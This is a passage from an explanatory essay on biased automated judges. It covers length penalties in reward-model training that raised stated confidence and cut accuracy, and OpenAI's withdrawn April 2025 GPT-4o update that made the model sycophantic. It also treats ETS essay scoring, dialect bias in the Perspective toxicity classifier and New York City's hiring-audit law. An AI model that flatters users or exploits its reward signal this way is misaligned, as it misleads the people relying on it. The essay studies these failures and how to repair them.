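Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution during training. They used GRPO to train a small Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They ran each version four times.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
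| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked and did no harm. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

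The result is weaker evidence about how the length penalty did harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a strong length penalty could make answers worse directly, without shifting any pressure onto confidence. The penalty's size was also fixed in advance, whereas a careful repair would match it to the judge's actual preference for length. *One Bias After Another* had found that this reward model already marked down long-winded answers to maths questions. A better-matched penalty might have done less harm.

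Lamparth and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, which did not change significantly in this run. They had reason to expect that a penalty on length might favour it. In 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

They then re-tested two published repairs for length bias using best-of-N selection with five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. Across all the answers to one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of them, the correlation was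 stronger than before the repair. On maths questions, the same four models' bias towards longer answers grew. For one reward model, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

The other repair, the deletion method from *One Bias After Another*, improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

### What would count as a successful repair

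Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to establish a successful repair. In five, including the two they re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that a policy improved but did not track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in a policy's true quality. None measured how confident the policy's answers were, even though penalising length is likely to discourage hedging. Many of these repairs may have worked, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether they removed a bias or replaced it with another.

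Lamparth and colleagues propose comparing the policies that result from the original and repaired judges. Their Theorem 3.10 shows that measuring the change in true quality and in every unwanted feature is enough to classify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to report. They recommend using the repaired judge for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also advise repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families and reporting whether the repair changed the scale of the scores.

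In the two-feature example, a developer would need only about 240 answers from each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in confident answers from 61% to 73%. The developer could then remove the confidence bonus too, which would return both features to 50%. Repairing several biases at once would still require this test, because the combined repair can pass an audit and yet push a policy towards something else.

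True quality is harder to measure when there is no answer key, because the raters who supply new judgements may share the bias that the repair was meant to remove. The list of measured features is also never complete, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even a good result shows only that no substitution occurred among those features. A developer who tracked length, confidence and sycophancy would miss a shift towards jargon. An automated search like the one Wang and colleagues ran on Skywork could extend the list if it sampled answers both from policies trained with the old judge and from policies trained with the repaired one.

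## Do those who run automated judges correct them in practice?

A developer that could find and fix a bias in its judge may never look for it, or may find it and not fix it. The best-documented recent case of what a large developer does is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025, withdrew it within days, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

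### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that in choosing these signals, the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

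Neither account gives the weights, but an invented example shows how much they can matter. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.3 lower than a correcting one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores it 0.5 higher. If the click signal has a fifth of the total weight, the combined gap is −0.14, and at β = 5 a policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing 18%. If it has half the weight, the gap is +0.10 and the policy ends up agreeing 41% of the time. An auditor who tested each signal separately would find the same two biases in both cases.

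OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good before it released the GPT-4o update, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

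The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks would do well on it. OpenAI's researchers had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the same pool of people who trained it.

OpenAI reversed the release within five days. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, its monitoring and users' complaints had made the problem clear, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and changing the habits of human advisers serving that many people would probably take much longer.

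That speed supports the reply to the critics, but the way OpenAI found the problem does not. Sycophancy was already a well-known bias with published tests, yet OpenAI discovered it from the behaviour of a released product. The bias was also large enough for people to notice within two days. If an update had raised the share of confidently worded answers from 30% to 39%, as the 0.405 bonus does at β = 1, nobody might have complained.

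Restoring an older model also doesn't repair the judge. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes are sensible, but the two accounts appeared within a week of the rollback, too early to show whether the changes worked.

### Essay scoring with a human check

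Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has studied the biases of an automated judge for much longer. Its e-rater software measures features of an essay and combines them in a weighted sum fitted to human scores, much as Goldberg's formulas imitated clinicians. For most groups of test-takers, e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. It did not do this for essays from Taiwan, although the two places share a language.

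Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the causes of such gaps in an older version of the test. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater computes a weighted sum of an essay's features. For instance, a rater might refuse to give a high mark to any essay that ignores the question, but in e-rater's score good grammar and vocabulary could make up for that. A weighted sum can't reproduce such a rule exactly, however many human scores the developer collects.

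The study did not determine whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault. Human raters are an imperfect standard, and ETS (2013) lists stereotyping and drifting criteria among their errors.

According to Ramineni and Williamson, the gaps did not harm test-takers' results, because ETS used e-rater only to check human scores. One person scored each essay, and if e-rater roughly agreed, that score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, adding a further reading if they were more than a point apart. This check does not catch a bias that the first rater and e-rater share, because a shared bias produces no disagreement and so no second reading.

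ETS also tested this safeguard by deliberately biasing e-rater. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, a 2014 report, researchers introduced a bias like the one that might come from training the software on weaker test-takers. The number of essays needing another reading rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement between scores on the writing measure also rose, presumably because more essays had two human readers. With this design, a biased judge adds the cost of extra human readings but does little harm to anyone's score.

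ETS thus limited the bias without removing it, and in 2018 its researchers still saw a need to find the root causes. A developer training a chatbot can't easily do the same, because people would have to read every answer.

Newer judges need the same scrutiny. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes an ETS experiment in which GPT-4o scored 13,121 student essays from 1 to 6, using the same guide as expert human raters. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, which was 0.9 below the human average of 3.7. For Asian American students, the gap was about a quarter of a point wider, although neither the model nor the raters were told students' race or ethnicity. Adding 0.9 to every score would correct the overall average but not the extra gap for Asian American students.

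Some of that extra loss may be unrelated to ethnicity. The human raters gave Asian American students 4.3 on average, well above the overall figure, and a judge that avoids high marks would lower the scores of any group of strong essays more. Comparing essays that received the same human score would help separate the two explanations.

### Perspective and African American English

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched a free toxicity classifier called Perspective in 2017. The classifier, trained on human labels, gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, which makes its history unusually easy to follow.

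In 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers reported that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 paper, describes how this can happen when identity terms appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. Jigsaw's researchers proposed measuring the bias with artificial test sentences, and the company later ran a public competition on it. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers.

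Academic researchers reported a second bias the following year. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias with all five datasets they tried. Some of the bias came from the raters, since people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. A developer could have shown raters that information when collecting new labels.

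Five years later, Perspective still tended to give higher toxicity scores to tweets containing African American English. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports its scores for 500 tweets. Of the tweets with at least one expression from a dictionary of African American English, a fifth scored about 0.55 or higher, a cut-off that other researchers had suggested for calling a text toxic. Among tweets with no such expressions, the top fifth started at 0.25.

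Those two sets of tweets may also differ in topic, and the differences in score were smaller in film reviews and interviews. But even for two sentences with the same meaning, Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. An open classifier with a version named "Unbiased" did worse, scoring the same sentences 0.02 and 0.53. Its developers had trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so efforts to correct one bias had evidently not removed the other.

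Jigsaw updated Perspective, but users often couldn't tell when. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark also changed. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain because slurs and coded language change. But it published no complete list of changes and gave users no way to keep an old version, so they could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the texts.

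Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases, but they could not establish whether the dialect bias came from the raters, their instructions or the texts, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or exactly how they had labelled the data. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts and asked the company to release its model versions and rating guidelines. They also caution that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse, but less evidence is available about them.

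### One judge in many decisions

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one system. Suppose a writer who hedges enters ten contests, each against an equally good but more confident rival. If a different person judges each contest, and each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the confident wording, the writer can expect to win four and has a 0.6% chance of losing them all. A single automated judge with the same bias, which must name a winner, will reject the writer all ten times.

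Different people's biases can also offset each other. If five of those ten judges prefer confident wording 60% of the time and the other five prefer hedging 60% of the time, the writer can expect to win half the contests. But a bias that all ten share will reduce the writer's chances in every contest, just as employers' shared preference for white-sounding names hurt applicants with Black-sounding names in Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

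Automated judges spread errors further when developers use them to build other systems. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues explain why using one classifier for both jobs is risky. If the classifier wrongly flags a dialect, filtering the training text with it will remove much of that dialect, and the resulting model will be worse at understanding the people who speak it. The same classifier will then give the model a good score for avoiding the dialect.

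A correction to an algorithm can also reach more patients than any training programme for doctors plausibly could. The health-care algorithm that Mullainathan studied scored about 80 million Americans, and in his talk for Chicago Booth he expected a corrected version to reach 50 million of them by the end of that year.

But correcting a judge does not correct the labels it has already produced or the models already trained with it. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, everyone who sent it new text got scores from the new version, but the datasets that researchers had labelled with the old version did not change, nor did the models they had trained on them. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the previous version. The developer of a public reward model can release a better one, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can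 keep using it, and any policy already trained against the old one does not change.

### Who can test a company's reward model?

Much of what researchers know about biased reward models comes from models that anyone can download, such as the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched. With a commercial chatbot, an outsider can normally test only the finished product.

Outsiders can find sycophancy or overconfidence this way, but they can't measure the bias in the judge. Suppose an outsider learns that confident answers rose from 30% to 76% during training. If confidence is unrelated to anything else the judge rewards, the rise fits either a reward gap of 0.405 under strong optimisation (β = 5) or a gap of about 2 under weak optimisation (β = 1). In the first case optimisation enlarged a mild bias, while in the second the judge's bias was already severe, and the two need different remedies.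 Most outsiders wouldn't know the 30% figure, because they can't query the starting policy.

An audit of the kind Mullainathan recommends requires both the algorithm and its training data. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update provide neither for its reward signals. They describe the signals' purpose in general terms, but not the weights, the raters or the measured biases. OpenAI says it describes safety testing in public system cards for big new launches. It had considered the April update too subtle to announce proactively, and admitted that its release notes gave too little information about the changes.

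Developers have a reason to correct some biases without being asked. In his talk, Mullainathan separated errors that hurt both the business and society from those that hurt only society. He expects companies to fix the first kind because they can make money by doing so, and wants regulators to look for the second. Sycophancy could be either kind. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and a commercial reason to withdraw it a few days later when users complained. A mild preference for confident wording might please users indefinitely, in which case developers would have little commercial reason to correct it.

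Mullainathan's greatest worry about regulation is that the companies would capture the regulator. They have a lot to lose, whereas the harm to each member of the public is small and hard to see.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires audits of some automated judges, though not of the reward models used to train chatbots. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers certain software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

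The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio can still comply.

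Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and a follow-up survey, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software's output outweighs every other criterion, or replaces or overrules human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

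Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have an incentive to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fines for publishing nothing have a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, by the researchers' estimate. The researchers can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but they would expect this pattern if employers had.

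A longer search found more audits, but they were not much more informative. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits*, every one they knew of up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants, and such software often includes automated scoring. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old one could follow a tool's results over time.

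Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found that these gaps could often conceal ratios below 0.8. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women above, another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the software advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

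The city did little to enforce the law. It relied on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The summary also mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of whether employers had complied. The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement may produce more published audits, but the law will still not require an employer to fix a biased tool.
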